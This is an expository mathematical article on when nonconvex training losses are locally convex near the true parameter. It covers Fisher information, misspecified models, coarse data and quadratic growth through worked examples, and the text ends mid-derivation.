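# Local convexity of nonconvex training losses near the true parameter, and what it implies for gradient-based recovery

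## What does it mean for a training loss to be convex near the true parameter?

Fitting a model means searching for the parameter values under which it best explains the data. A loss function scores each candidate, and the usual search method moves downhill on that function in small steps. If the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, small enough steps lead to the lowest point from any start. Most models with hidden variables, and almost all neural networks, have losses with several valleys and with saddle points between them. Many of these losses are still bowl-shaped in a neighbourhood of the true parameter, the one that generated the data. This property is called local convexity near the true parameter.

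### Models, likelihoods and losses

A parametric model is a collection of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ, which may be a single number or a vector with millions of entries. Choosing a model rules out all other distributions; for example, the Gaussian linear regression in the University of Michigan's *Least squares as maximum Gaussian likelihood* excludes any nonlinear dependence of the output on the inputs. A model is well-specified if it contains the distribution that generated the data, and the parameter of that distribution is the true parameter, θ*.

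Write p(y; θ) for the probability, or probability density, that the model with parameter θ gives to an observation y. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable. Logarithms turn a product over independent observations into a sum, and optimisation software conventionally minimises, so in practice the loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y; θ). It comes in two versions:

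- the sample loss, Lₙ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ; θ), averaged over the n observations at hand;
- the population loss, L(θ) = −E[log p(y; θ)], averaged over the distribution with parameter θ*.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2018), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Nonconvex Losses*, call the sample loss the empirical risk and the population loss the population risk. Only the sample loss can be computed when fitting a model, because the population loss depends on the unknown θ*. The population loss is the limit of the sample loss as n grows, and is much easier to analyse.

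The population loss also has a useful decomposition, which *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) gives for mixtures and which holds for any well-specified model:

L(θ) = KL(p(·; θ*) ‖ p(·; θ)) + a constant.

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So θ* is a global minimiser of the population loss, and the only other global minimisers are parameters that produce the same distribution as θ*.

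### Squared loss as a likelihood

Squared error looks like a different kind of objective, with no probabilities in it. Suppose, though, that each output is y = f(x; θ) + ε, where f is any function of the input x and ε is normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then

−log p(y | x; θ) = (y − f(x; θ))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

The last term does not involve θ, and the factor 1/σ² only rescales the loss, so the θ that minimises squared error also maximises the likelihood. Ma and Ng (2026) set up this noise model for linear f in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, but the calculation also holds for nonlinear f, such as a neural network.

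This brings in the teacher-student setting, a standard test bed for the theory of neural networks. A fixed network with weights θ*, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to match the labels. With unit noise on the labels the population loss is

L(θ) = ½ E[(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*))²] + a constant,

because the noise is independent of the input and the cross term averages to zero. Noise-free labels change only the constant. Teacher-student regression is therefore maximum likelihood in a well-specified model, provided the student is large enough to represent the teacher.

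### Gradient descent and curvature

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeats the step

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one example or a few at a time, which is cheaper and noisier. Either method sees only the slope where it currently stands. Gradient descent comes to rest at a critical point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, and this may be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

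Second derivatives tell these cases apart. The Hessian ∇²L(θ) is the matrix that collects them, and for a small displacement v

L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·v + ½ vᵀ ∇²L(θ) v.

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector. At a critical point, the gradient is zero, so the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes. If all the eigenvalues there are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle.

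A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For a twice-differentiable function on the whole parameter space, this is equivalent to the Hessian having no negative eigenvalue anywhere. Ahmadi (2018) covers this characterisation in lecture notes on convex optimisation, and also proves that every local minimum of a convex function is global, which is why convexity is so useful. If some point had a lower loss than a local minimum, the chord from the minimum to that point would slope down. The graph cannot rise above the chord, so the loss would fall immediately in that direction, and the starting point could not have been a local minimum.

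Convexity has two stronger forms. A strictly convex function lies strictly below its chords between their endpoints, so it has at most one minimiser. If it had two, its value at their midpoint would be lower than at either. A strongly convex function has all its Hessian eigenvalues above some fixed positive constant. The function θ⁴ is strictly but not strongly convex, since its second derivative is zero at θ = 0, where the curve is very flat. In linear regression, the textbook convex example, the squared loss is a convex quadratic in θ. Ma and Ng note that gradient descent on this loss always converges to the global minimum as long as the learning rate is not too large.

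A loss is locally convex if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues anywhere in some neighbourhood of θ*, and locally strongly convex if all the eigenvalues there exceed a positive constant. A ball around θ* in which the loss is convex is called a convex region. The loss need not be convex outside this ball.

### Why the whole loss is rarely convex

The one-hidden-layer network f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) has a fixed nonlinear function σ, and its hidden neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. Swapping neurons 1 and 2, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different parameter vector but the same output for every input. Similarly, if the data come from a mixture of k Gaussian clusters of equal weight, renumbering the clusters changes the parameter but not the distribution.

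*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) counts the global minima that reordering neurons produces. A network with r hidden neurons has r! separate global minima if it fits its data perfectly, could not do so with one neuron fewer, and has only one solution apart from reorderings. That is 24 minima for four neurons and more than 3.6 million for ten. With several hidden layers the factorials multiply, so three layers of four neurons give 24³ = 13,824. The count for k units is "up to" k! because some exchanges change the distribution, such as swapping two clusters whose known proportions are 70% and 30%. Şimşek and colleagues leave out the popular ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, z). With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, so the minima form continuous families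 instead of isolated points.

A loss with two isolated global minima cannot be convex. Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020) observe in *From Symmetry to Geometry* that the global minimisers of a convex function form a convex set. So if two points minimise a convex loss, every point on the segment between them does too, and neither point is isolated. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser.

An averaging argument shows that the loss cannot be convex everywhere if the teacher really needs its k different neurons. Averaging the parameter vectors of all k! reordered copies of the teacher gives a network whose neurons all have the same weights. Every reordered copy attains the minimum loss, so if the loss were convex, the average would attain it too. Then k copies of a single blended neuron would fit the data as well as the k different ones, which contradicts the assumption about the teacher.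 Symmetry alone does not rule out convexity, however. Zhang and colleagues give the example ½‖θ‖², which is convex and unchanged by rotation. Its minimiser is the origin, which every rotation leaves in place. Convexity can fail when the symmetry moves the minimiser to a different point.

How much of the nonconvexity comes from relabelling depends on the model. For two Gaussians of equal weight, relabelling explains the multiple minima. Mei and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the sample loss has two global minima, which differ by a swap of the two components, and saddle points connecting them. With three or more components, there can also be local minima that are worse than the global ones and that relabelling doesn't explain. *Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* notes that standard algorithms are then guaranteed only to reach some local minimum. These minima can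 arise because a model with hidden variables computes the probability of each observation by summing over the hidden variables' possible values, and the negative logarithm of such a sum is generally not convex in the parameters.

### Recovering the parameter and predicting well

A parameter can predict well without being close to θ*. *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou, 2025) studies an economic model, going back to Roy, that illustrates this. Workers choose among k occupations such as hunting, fishing and woodcutting. For a worker with features x, occupation i would pay x·wᵢ* plus random noise, and each worker takes whichever job pays most. The analyst sees the features and the income, but not the occupation. The analyst can forecast incomes knowing only the distribution of the maximum, but needs the individual vectors w₁*, …, wₖ* to learn how the features that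 raise pay in hunting differ from those that raise pay in fishing.

Reordering the vectors does not change what the analyst sees, so even with perfect data the analyst could not tell which vector belongs to fishing. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore aim to recover the vectors up to reordering, which is the most any method can do. In general, recovery means finding an estimate close to θ* or to one of its symmetric copies.

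Recovering θ* is also harder than predicting well. When the sample loss is uniformly close to the population loss, a minimiser of the sample loss nearly minimises the population loss, which guarantees good prediction. Mei and colleagues point out that bounding the distance to the true parameter requires additional conditions on the population loss. If that loss is almost flat in some direction, a parameter far from θ* in that direction can predict almost as well as θ*.

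### An example with one parameter

A model with one parameter illustrates all of this. Let y be normal with mean θ² and variance 1, and let the true parameter be θ* = 1. We can estimate θ² from the data, but not the sign of θ. This is a one-dimensional, real-valued version of phase retrieval, the imaging problem of reconstructing a signal from magnitudes alone. Zhang and colleagues use a nearly identical toy loss for that problem.

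The negative log-likelihood of one observation is ½(y − θ²)² + ½ log 2π. Under the true distribution y has mean 1 and variance 1, so the average of (y − θ²)² is 1 + (θ² − 1)², and the population loss is

L(θ) = ½(θ² − 1)² + a constant.

Its first derivative is 2θ(θ² − 1), which vanishes at −1, 0 and 1. Its second derivative is 6θ² − 2.

| θ | Loss above the minimum | First derivative | Second derivative |
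|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 0.222 | −0.770 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.781 | 3.75 | 11.5 |

The graph is a W with rounded corners, with global minima at 1 and −1, which give the same distribution, and a local maximum at 0. The second derivative is negative for θ between −0.577 and 0.577, so the loss as a whole is nonconvex, but it is convex for all θ above 0.577. The largest ball around θ* = 1 on which the loss is convex therefore has radius 1 − 1/√3 ≈ 0.423. In terms of the mean μ = θ², the same loss is the parabola ½(μ − 1)², so in this model the nonconvexity comes entirely from how θ parameterises the distributions.

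Li, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, analysed the loss ¼‖uuᵀ − xxᵀ‖² for a fixed vector u in any number of dimensions. In one dimension with u = 1, this is half the loss above. They divided the space into a zone around the origin where some direction has negative curvature, a zone around u and −u where the loss is strongly convex, and a remainder where the gradient is too large for descent to stall. Their strongly convex zone extends one eighth of the length of u from each minimum. This is a conservative bound, since the one-dimensional loss stays convex up to 0.423 from each minimum.

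Nonconvex losses often curve upward around the parameter that generated the data, though nothing in their definition requires it. *Finding the Sparsest Vectors in a Subspace* (2020) describes many nonconvex problems in which the minimisers are approximate copies of the truth and the loss around them is strongly convex or has some similar regularity. For likelihoods, a general explanation comes from the Fisher information, the covariance matrix of the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ*.

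Local convexity can help gradient descent when it starts near a minimiser. For a rank-one matrix problem like the one Li and colleagues studied, *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) proves that gradient descent converges to either minimiser if it starts close enough, reducing the error by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Kalavasis and colleagues use local convexity to show that SGD recovers the parameters of the occupation model when it starts near them. An ordinary start may be far from the convex region or lead to a different minimum. In the example, gradient descent with small steps converges to −1 from every negative θ.

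## Why is the curvature at the true parameter never negative?

The curvature at the true parameter θ* is never negative because θ* minimises the population loss, and a smooth function cannot curve downward at a minimum. Calculating the Hessian takes longer, but it also gives the size of the curvature and shows why the curvature can be negative away from θ*.

### The true parameter is a minimiser

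The population loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence plus a constant, so θ* minimises it as long as a divergence is never negative. The proof of that, in Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Since −log is convex and y comes from the distribution with parameter θ*,

L(θ) − L(θ*) = E[−log(p(y; θ)/p(y; θ*))] ≥ −log E[p(y; θ)/p(y; θ*)] = −log ∫ p(y; θ) dy = −log 1 = 0.

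Equality holds only if the ratio of the two densities is constant, so only parameters that give the same distribution as θ* can match its loss.

Suppose that L is twice differentiable and that θ* is not on the boundary of the parameter space. The gradient at θ* is zero, so a short step of length t in a direction v changes the loss by about ½t² vᵀ∇²L(θ*)v. If this quantity were negative for some v, a short enough step would take the loss below its minimum. The Hessian at θ* is therefore positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

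This argument requires no assumptions about hidden variables or the number of minima, and it applies at every symmetric copy of θ*. But it shows only that the curvature is not negative, which would also be true if the Hessian were all zeros.

### The Hessian at the true parameter is the Fisher information

The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood, s(y; θ) = ∇log p(y; θ) = ∇p/p. Differentiating once more with the quotient rule gives, for a single observation,

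−∇² log p = s sᵀ − ∇²p / p.

The outer product s sᵀ is the matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of s. It is never negative in any direction, because vᵀs sᵀv = (v·s)². The matrix ∇²p/p can have either sign. At θ*, though, its average is

∫ (∇²p / p) p dy = ∫ ∇²p dy = ∇² ∫ p dy = ∇² 1 = 0.

The density in the denominator cancels against the density that generated the data, and the total probability is 1 for every θ, so its second derivative is zero. What remains is

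∇²L(θ*) = E[s sᵀ] = I(θ*).

The same cancellation, applied to first derivatives, shows that the score has mean zero at θ*. So E[s sᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the score, which is the Fisher information I(θ*). Duchi (2024), in *A short note on Inference and Asymptotic Normality*, goes through these steps and connects them to estimation. With n observations, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal with covariance I(θ*)⁻¹/n, so the estimate is most precise in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

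In the running example, y is normal with mean θ² and variance 1, so the score is 2θ(y − θ²). At the true parameter θ* = 1, the score is 2(y − 1). Its variance, the Fisher information, is (2θ*)² = 4, which equals the second derivative of the population loss, 6θ² − 2, at θ = 1.

The curvature at the true parameter can be negative for a single observation. The loss on one y has second derivative 6θ² − 2y, which at θ = 1 is 6 − 2y. This is negative when y exceeds 3, which happens for about 2.3% of observations. Only the average over the data distribution is guaranteed not to be negative, and in a finite sample the cancellation is approximate.

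The derivation also takes a derivative outside an integral, which is not always valid. For example, suppose y is uniform between 0 and θ. The population loss is then log θ for θ ≥ θ* and infinite below θ*, because a smaller θ makes some of the data impossible. The true parameter is still the minimiser, but just above it the second derivative is −1/θ², which is negative. The usual assumption that the set of possible observations does not change with θ rules this out.

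### Squared loss and the Gauss-Newton term

For squared loss there is a more direct calculation. The Hessian of ½(y − f(x; θ))² is

∇f ∇fᵀ + (f(x; θ) − y) ∇²f.

The Gauss-Newton term, ∇f ∇fᵀ, is an outer product, so it is never negative. With normal noise of variance 1, its average over the inputs is the Fisher information. The residual term is the curvature of f multiplied by the prediction error, and it can have either sign. At θ* the prediction error is −ε, the noise with its sign reversed. The noise averages to zero at every input x, so the residual term does too, leaving only the Gauss-Newton term on average.

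*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton term by the total size of the residuals times a bound on the curvature of f. The split is also standard in engineering, where *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) uses it to study which parts of an unknown physical field a set of measurements can determine.

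This version assumes only that f(x; θ*) is the average of y at each x, which is a weaker assumption than a well-specified model. The noise could be skewed, or larger for some inputs than for others, and the squared loss would still have no negative curvature at θ*. In a teacher-student problem with noise-free labels, the residual at the teacher's weights is zero on every example.

Something similar holds for exponential families, which include the normal distribution, the Poisson distribution and the distribution of yes-or-no outcomes in logistic regression. Each has a natural parameter, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the log-odds. *The limited-memory recursive variational Gaussian approximation (L-RVGA)* (2023) gives the Hessian as a covariance term, which is never negative, minus the second derivative of the natural parameter times the observation's deviation from its mean. If the natural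 parameter is linear in θ, as in ordinary linear regression and logistic regression, its second derivative is zero and the loss is convex everywhere, whatever the data.

### Logistic regression with noisy labels

A small change to logistic regression can remove that global convexity. *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2020) studies data in which some recorded labels are wrong. One application is a protein dataset with about 2.5 million variants labelled as functional and 1.5 million unlabelled variants, many of which are also functional.

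The true label is 1 with probability μ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t = x·β. A true 0 appears as 1 with probability ρ₀, and a true 1 appears as 0 with probability ρ₁. Song and colleagues take both rates as known, with a sum below 1. The recorded label z is therefore 1 with probability

q(t) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) μ(t).

Let h(t) = log(q/(1 − q)) be the log-odds of the recorded label. With clean labels h(t) is simply t, but label noise bends it into a curve. The second derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to t is

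q(1 − q) h′(t)² + (q(t) − z) h″(t),

and multiplying by x xᵀ gives the Hessian in β. The part with h′(t)² is never negative. The part with q(t) − z can have either sign, but at the true β the label z has mean q(t), so this part averages to zero.

To illustrate the cancellation, suppose that 20% of labels flip in each direction and a case has t = 3. Its true label is 1 with probability 95%, and its recorded label is 1 with probability 77%.

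- If the recorded label is 1, the second derivative is 0.033.
- If the recorded label is 0, the second derivative is −0.093.

At the true parameter, the two labels occur 77% and 23% of the time. The average second derivative, weighted by these frequencies, is 0.004, which is the Fisher information. With clean labels, the second derivative would be 0.045 for either label.

Now suppose that t = 3 is the wrong value. In the simplest model, every case shares the same t. If the true value is 0, half the recorded labels are 1 and the average second derivative at t = 3 is −0.030, so the population loss is not convex. But it has only one minimum. Its first derivative is (q(t) − q(0))h′(t), which is zero only at t = 0 because q and h both increase with t. Song and colleagues note that some generalised linear models, the family that includes this one, have a population loss like this, which is nonconvex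 but has a single minimum and is strongly convex around it. Unlike in the mixture models, the nonconvexity here does not come from relabelling.

Song and colleagues restore convexity by replacing the likelihood with another loss. They use the ordinary logistic loss, with (z − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) in place of the label, because it has the same mean as the clean label. This loss is convex everywhere but uses the data less efficiently. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and 20 features, its 95% confidence intervals had an average width of 0.387, compared with 0.362 for maximum likelihood.

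### Why the loss need not be convex elsewhere

The Fisher information is a covariance matrix, so it is positive semi-definite at every θ. Since it is also the Hessian of the loss at θ*, it's easy to conclude that the loss is convex everywhere. This is a mistake, because the two matrices average over different data:

I(θ) = E[−∇² log p(y; θ)], with y drawn from θ;

∇²L(θ) = E[−∇² log p(y; θ)], with y drawn from θ*.

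They agree at θ = θ*. Elsewhere, the average of ∇²p/p under the true distribution is ∫ ∇²p(y; θ) · p(y; θ*)/p(y; θ) dy. The densities no longer cancel, so this integral need not be zero. Geyer (2013) makes the same point about the derivation in *5601 Notes*: "all the θ's must be the same θ".

In the running example, f is θ², so the Gauss-Newton term is (2θ)² = 4θ², which is also the Fisher information at θ. The residual term averages 2(θ² − 1).

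| θ | Fisher information at θ | Average residual term | Second derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

At θ = 0.5, the Fisher information is 1, which would be the curvature if the data had mean 0.25. But the data have mean 1, so the model underpredicts and the residual term contributes −1.5. Above θ = 1, the model overpredicts, so the residual term adds curvature.

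The mistaken conclusion happens to be true for linear and logistic regression, because the second derivative in these models does not depend on y, so the distribution of y does not affect it. Most people first meet Fisher information in these models, which may be why the mistake is common.

### When the curvature is strictly positive

The curvature in a direction v is vᵀI(θ*)v = E[(v·s)²]. This is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if v·s is zero for almost every observation. Since v·s is the rate of change of log p as the parameter moves along v, the curvature is positive unless moving along v leaves the distribution of the data unchanged to first order.

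ReLU networks have such directions because their minima form continuous families along which the loss is flat. A discrete symmetry does not by itself create a flat direction. In the running example, θ = 1 and θ = −1 give the same distribution, but the Fisher information at 1 is still 4 because it depends only on how the distribution changes near θ = 1.

Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, describe the information matrix as a measure of how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the parameter. A parameter is locally identifiable if no other parameter near it gives the same distribution. Rothenberg (1971) proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under weak regularity conditions, local identifiability is equivalent to the information matrix being nonsingular, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalue. One condition is that the rank of the matrix stays constant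 near the parameter. This condition fails at θ* = 0 in the running example, where the curvature is zero although no other parameter gives the same distribution.

Strict positivity also extends the result from a point to a neighbourhood. Eigenvalues change continuously with the Hessian, so if the Hessian varies continuously and its eigenvalues are all positive at θ*, they stay positive within some distance of θ*. Chen (2025), in *An introduction on basic learning theories of M-estimation*, proves local strong convexity this way, assuming an invertible Hessian at the minimiser and a bound on the third derivatives. If an eigenvalue is zero at θ*, the loss may have negative curvature arbitrarily close to θ*.

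### When the model is wrong

If the data come from a density g outside the model, the population loss is KL(g ‖ p(·; θ)) plus a constant. Statisticians often call its minimiser θ† the pseudo-true parameter. If θ† is not on the boundary, the Hessian there is still positive semi-definite, because θ† is a minimiser. The Hessian identity no longer holds, because g does not cancel the p in the denominator of ∇²p/p.

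When the model is wrong, Fisher information has to be replaced by two matrices. Geyer writes V for the covariance of the score and J for the expected Hessian of the negative log-likelihood. The estimate's covariance is then J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich. It reduces to I(θ*)⁻¹/n when the model is right, an assumption Duchi calls "frankly, bonkers". Applied work also has to distinguish the two matrices. *Mind the second gap* (2026), on estimating signals from data with gaps, tracks both at the pseudo-true point.

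The mildest case is a model with the right mean and the wrong noise variance. Suppose y in the running example has mean 1 and variance 9, while the model still assumes variance 1. The best-fitting parameters are still 1 and −1, and the second derivative at 1 is still 4, but the variance of the score there is 4 × 9 = 36. If the data have no noise, the second derivative is still 4 and the variance of the score is 0.

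So it is risky to estimate curvature from the size of the gradients on individual examples, as some machine-learning methods do. Kunstner and colleagues point out that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. These gradients are then nearly zero, but the Hessian generally is not. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model is correct. In their logistic regression experiments, the classifiers reached at least 85% accuracy on data that violated the model's assumptions, and 73% on data that satisfied them.

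One way to check a model is to test whether V and J are equal. Shalizi mentions such tests in a review of a book by the econometrician Halbert White, who developed much of this theory. A clear difference is evidence against the model, but V and J can be equal even when the model is wrong. *Asymptotic Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators Under Misspecified Models* (2012) repeats an example of White's, in which the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. V and J are then equal for any data with the skewness and kurtosis of a normal distribution, even if the data are not normal.

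If the mean is wrong, the residual term need not vanish and can cancel the curvature contributed by the Fisher information. Let each observation be a pair of numbers with independent normal noise of variance 1, and let the model put their mean at (θ, θ²), a point on a parabola. Changing θ always changes the mean, and the Fisher information is 1 + 4θ², which is never less than 1. Now let the true mean be (0, c). Up to a constant, the population loss is ½θ² + ½(θ² − c)², and its second derivative at θ = 0 is 1 − 2c.

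- For c = ¼, the best fit is θ = 0, and the residual term has cancelled half the curvature.
- For c = ½, the best fit is still θ = 0, but the curvature there is zero.
- For c = 1, θ = 0 is a local maximum, and there are two best fits, at about 0.71 and −0.71.

The two best fits for c = 1 give different distributions, with means (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), and neither generated the data.

Positive curvature is therefore no evidence that a true parameter exists. If the data in the running example had mean −1, no value of θ² could match it. The population loss would be ½(θ² + 1)² plus a constant, which is convex everywhere because its second derivative, 6θ² + 2, is always positive. Gradient descent with small enough steps would reach the minimum at θ = 0 from any start, but the fitted distribution would have mean 0 instead of −1.

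## What do information preservation and quadratic growth guarantee?

The curvature at θ* is positive if a small move of the parameter in every direction changes the distribution of the observations roughly in proportion to the length of the move. In a model with hidden variables, this is often hard to check from the Hessian. Information preservation states the requirement in terms of a distance between distributions. It implies quadratic growth: the loss rises at least as fast as a multiple of the squared distance from θ*. Quadratic growth in turn gives a lower bound on the curvature at θ*. Neither property determines how far from θ* the loss stays convex.

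### Coarse data

Information preservation comes from the study of coarse data, where the learner sees only which set of a partition contains the sample. If a form rounds a rating of 4.7 to 5, its reader learns only that the rating was between 4.5 and 5.5. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two experts label photographs of pets. A dog expert labels a random half, naming the breed of every dog but writing only "cat" for a cat. A cat expert labels the other half and does the reverse. The occupation model also produces coarse data, since an analyst who observes an income y learns only that the largest of the k potential incomes is y.

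Let x be normal with unknown mean μ and identity covariance, and let P be the set, or cell, that the learner observes. The probability of P is the integral of the normal density over it. Differentiating minus its logarithm twice and averaging gives

∇²L(μ) = I − E[Cov_μ(x | x ∈ P)],

where Cov_μ is the covariance that x would have inside the cell if the mean were μ. A learner who sees x exactly has no uncertainty left inside the cell, so the Hessian is the identity. In one dimension with variance 1, rounding to the nearest integer leaves a variance of about 0.08 inside a typical cell, so the curvature at the true mean falls from 1 to about 0.92.

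Whether the loss is convex everywhere depends on the shape of the cells. Fotakis and colleagues show that the loss is convex in μ whenever all the cells are convex, because restricting a normal distribution to a convex set never raises its variance in any direction.

Nonconvex cells can raise the variance. Suppose x is a single number and the learner sees only |x|, so each cell is a pair {−x, x}. At μ = 0, the two signs are equally likely and the conditional variance is x², which averages 1 + μ*². The second derivative of the loss at μ = 0 is therefore −μ*², which is negative unless μ* = 0. The means μ* and −μ* give the same distribution of |x|, so when μ* ≠ 0 the loss has two global minima with a hump between them.

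Nonconvex cells can also make the problem computationally hard. Fotakis and colleagues proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general find a mean that even approximately reproduces the distribution of the observed cells. Their proof needs only simple sets, such as ellipsoids and their complements.

### When a convex partition hides the mean

A convex loss can still be flat. For example, if the only cell is the whole space, every mean fits equally well. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data*, call a set a slab in direction v if it contains the entire line in direction v through each of its points. They show that a convex partition fails to identify the mean exactly when almost all its cells are slabs in the same direction.

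One half of the proof is easy. If every cell is a slab in direction v, shifting the mean along v changes no cell's probability, so the data carry no information about that component of the mean.

For the other half, suppose some μ ≠ μ* fits as well as μ*. The loss is convex, so every point between them is also a minimiser, and the curvature at μ* is zero in the direction u from μ* to μ. By the Hessian formula, the conditional variance of u·x averages 1 over the cells. No convex cell can have a variance above 1, so almost every cell has a variance of 1. The paper proves that a convex cell has this variance only if it is a slab in direction u.

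"Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume. The paper's example divides the plane into vertical lines and cuts one of them into two half-lines. The half-lines are not slabs, but a normal sample lands on them with probability zero, so the vertical coordinate of the mean still cannot be identified. Rounding every coordinate to a grid creates bounded boxes, which are never slabs, so the mean stays identifiable. In one dimension the only slab is the whole line, and a single threshold is enough to identify the mean.

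The characterisation does not depend on μ*, so a convex partition identifies either every mean or none. Identifiability is a yes-or-no property and does not guarantee positive curvature in general, as the running example with θ* = 0 shows. A lower bound on the curvature requires measuring how much the distribution changes with the parameter.

### Two definitions of information preservation

That measure is the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

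Fotakis and colleagues define information preservation as a ratio. Coarsening is α-information preserving, with α between 0 and 1, if for every two distributions D¹ and D² of the exact data,

TV(coarse D¹, coarse D²) ≥ α · TV(D¹, D²).

In the pet example, α = 1/2 because each photograph has an even chance of going to the expert who will name its breed. The number of coarse examples the algorithm needs grows as 1/α². This definition is demanding, because if the only partition puts two labels in the same cell, then α = 0. A distribution concentrated on one of those labels cannot be distinguished from one concentrated on the other. For the normal problem, the 2026 paper compares only the true normal distribution with normals that have other means.

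The ratio measures only the information that coarsening destroys, so it can equal 1 even when the exact data don't determine the parameter. In the running example, α = 1 because the learner sees y itself, but the learner still cannot recover the sign of θ.

For the occupation model, Kalavasis and colleagues replaced the distance between the exact distributions with the distance between the parameters. Let P_θ be the distribution of whatever the learner observes. Information preservation at radius R means that

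TV(P_θ, P_θ*) ≥ min{1, α‖θ − θ*‖} whenever ‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ R.

The minimum is there only because total variation cannot exceed 1. This version applies to any parametric model, coarse or not, and we use it from here on.

The radius is necessary because of symmetry. Exchanging the vectors for hunting and fishing leaves the distribution of incomes unchanged, so the total variation is zero even though the parameter has changed. In a model with interchangeable parts, α can therefore be positive only if R is smaller than the distance from θ* to its nearest symmetric copy. In the running example, the copy of θ* = 1 is −1, so R must be below 2.

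For normal means, the ratio version of information preservation implies the local version. Two normal distributions with identity covariance and means a distance r apart are at total variation distance 2Φ(r/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is at least 0.383r for r up to 1. A partition with ratio α therefore preserves information in the local sense, with constant 0.383α at radius 1.

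### From information to growth

The link to the loss is Pinsker's inequality, KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)². Its proof is short and uses coarsening.

1. Let A be the event on which P and Q differ most, with probabilities a = P(A) and b = Q(A), so that TV(P, Q) = |a − b|. Replace each observation with a record of whether A happened. Discarding information never increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the original divergence is at least that of the two-outcome distributions.
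2. The derivative of the two-outcome divergence with respect to b is (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is at most ¼, the size of the derivative is at least 4|b − a|. The divergence is zero at b = a, and integrating from there gives at least 2(b − a)².

In a well-specified model the excess of the population loss over its minimum is exactly KL(P_θ* ‖ P_θ). Information preservation therefore gives, for every θ within distance R of θ*,

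L(θ) − L(θ*) ≥ 2 TV(P_θ, P_θ*)² ≥ min{2, 2α²‖θ − θ*‖²}.

This is quadratic growth with constant 2α², as long as α‖θ − θ*‖ is at most 1. It makes θ* the only minimiser within that radius. If θ has excess loss e and is in the ball where growth holds with constant c, then ‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ √(e/c). Good prediction therefore implies closeness to the true parameter, but only for parameters already known to be in the ball.

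Growth also limits how far the minimiser moves when something disturbs the loss. Add a linear term ξ·θ to L, and let θ̂ minimise the result over the ball. Then

c‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≤ ξ·(θ* − θ̂) ≤ ‖ξ‖ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖,

so the minimiser moves by at most ‖ξ‖/c. This argument does not use convexity. Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024), in *On the Growth of Nonconvex Functionals at Strict Local Minimizers*, proved a converse: if every linear term ξ moves the minimiser by at most κ‖ξ‖, the loss grows quadratically with constant at least 1/(4κ). Growth and this kind of stability are therefore equivalent up to a factor of four in the constant. Both describe where the lowest point in the ball is, and neither guarantees that an algorithm can reach it.

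### From growth to curvature at the true parameter

Suppose that the loss is twice differentiable at θ* and grows quadratically with constant c. Take a step of length t from θ* in a unit direction v. The gradient at θ* is zero, so

½t² vᵀ∇²L(θ*)v + (terms smaller than t²) = L(θ* + tv) − L(θ*) ≥ ct².

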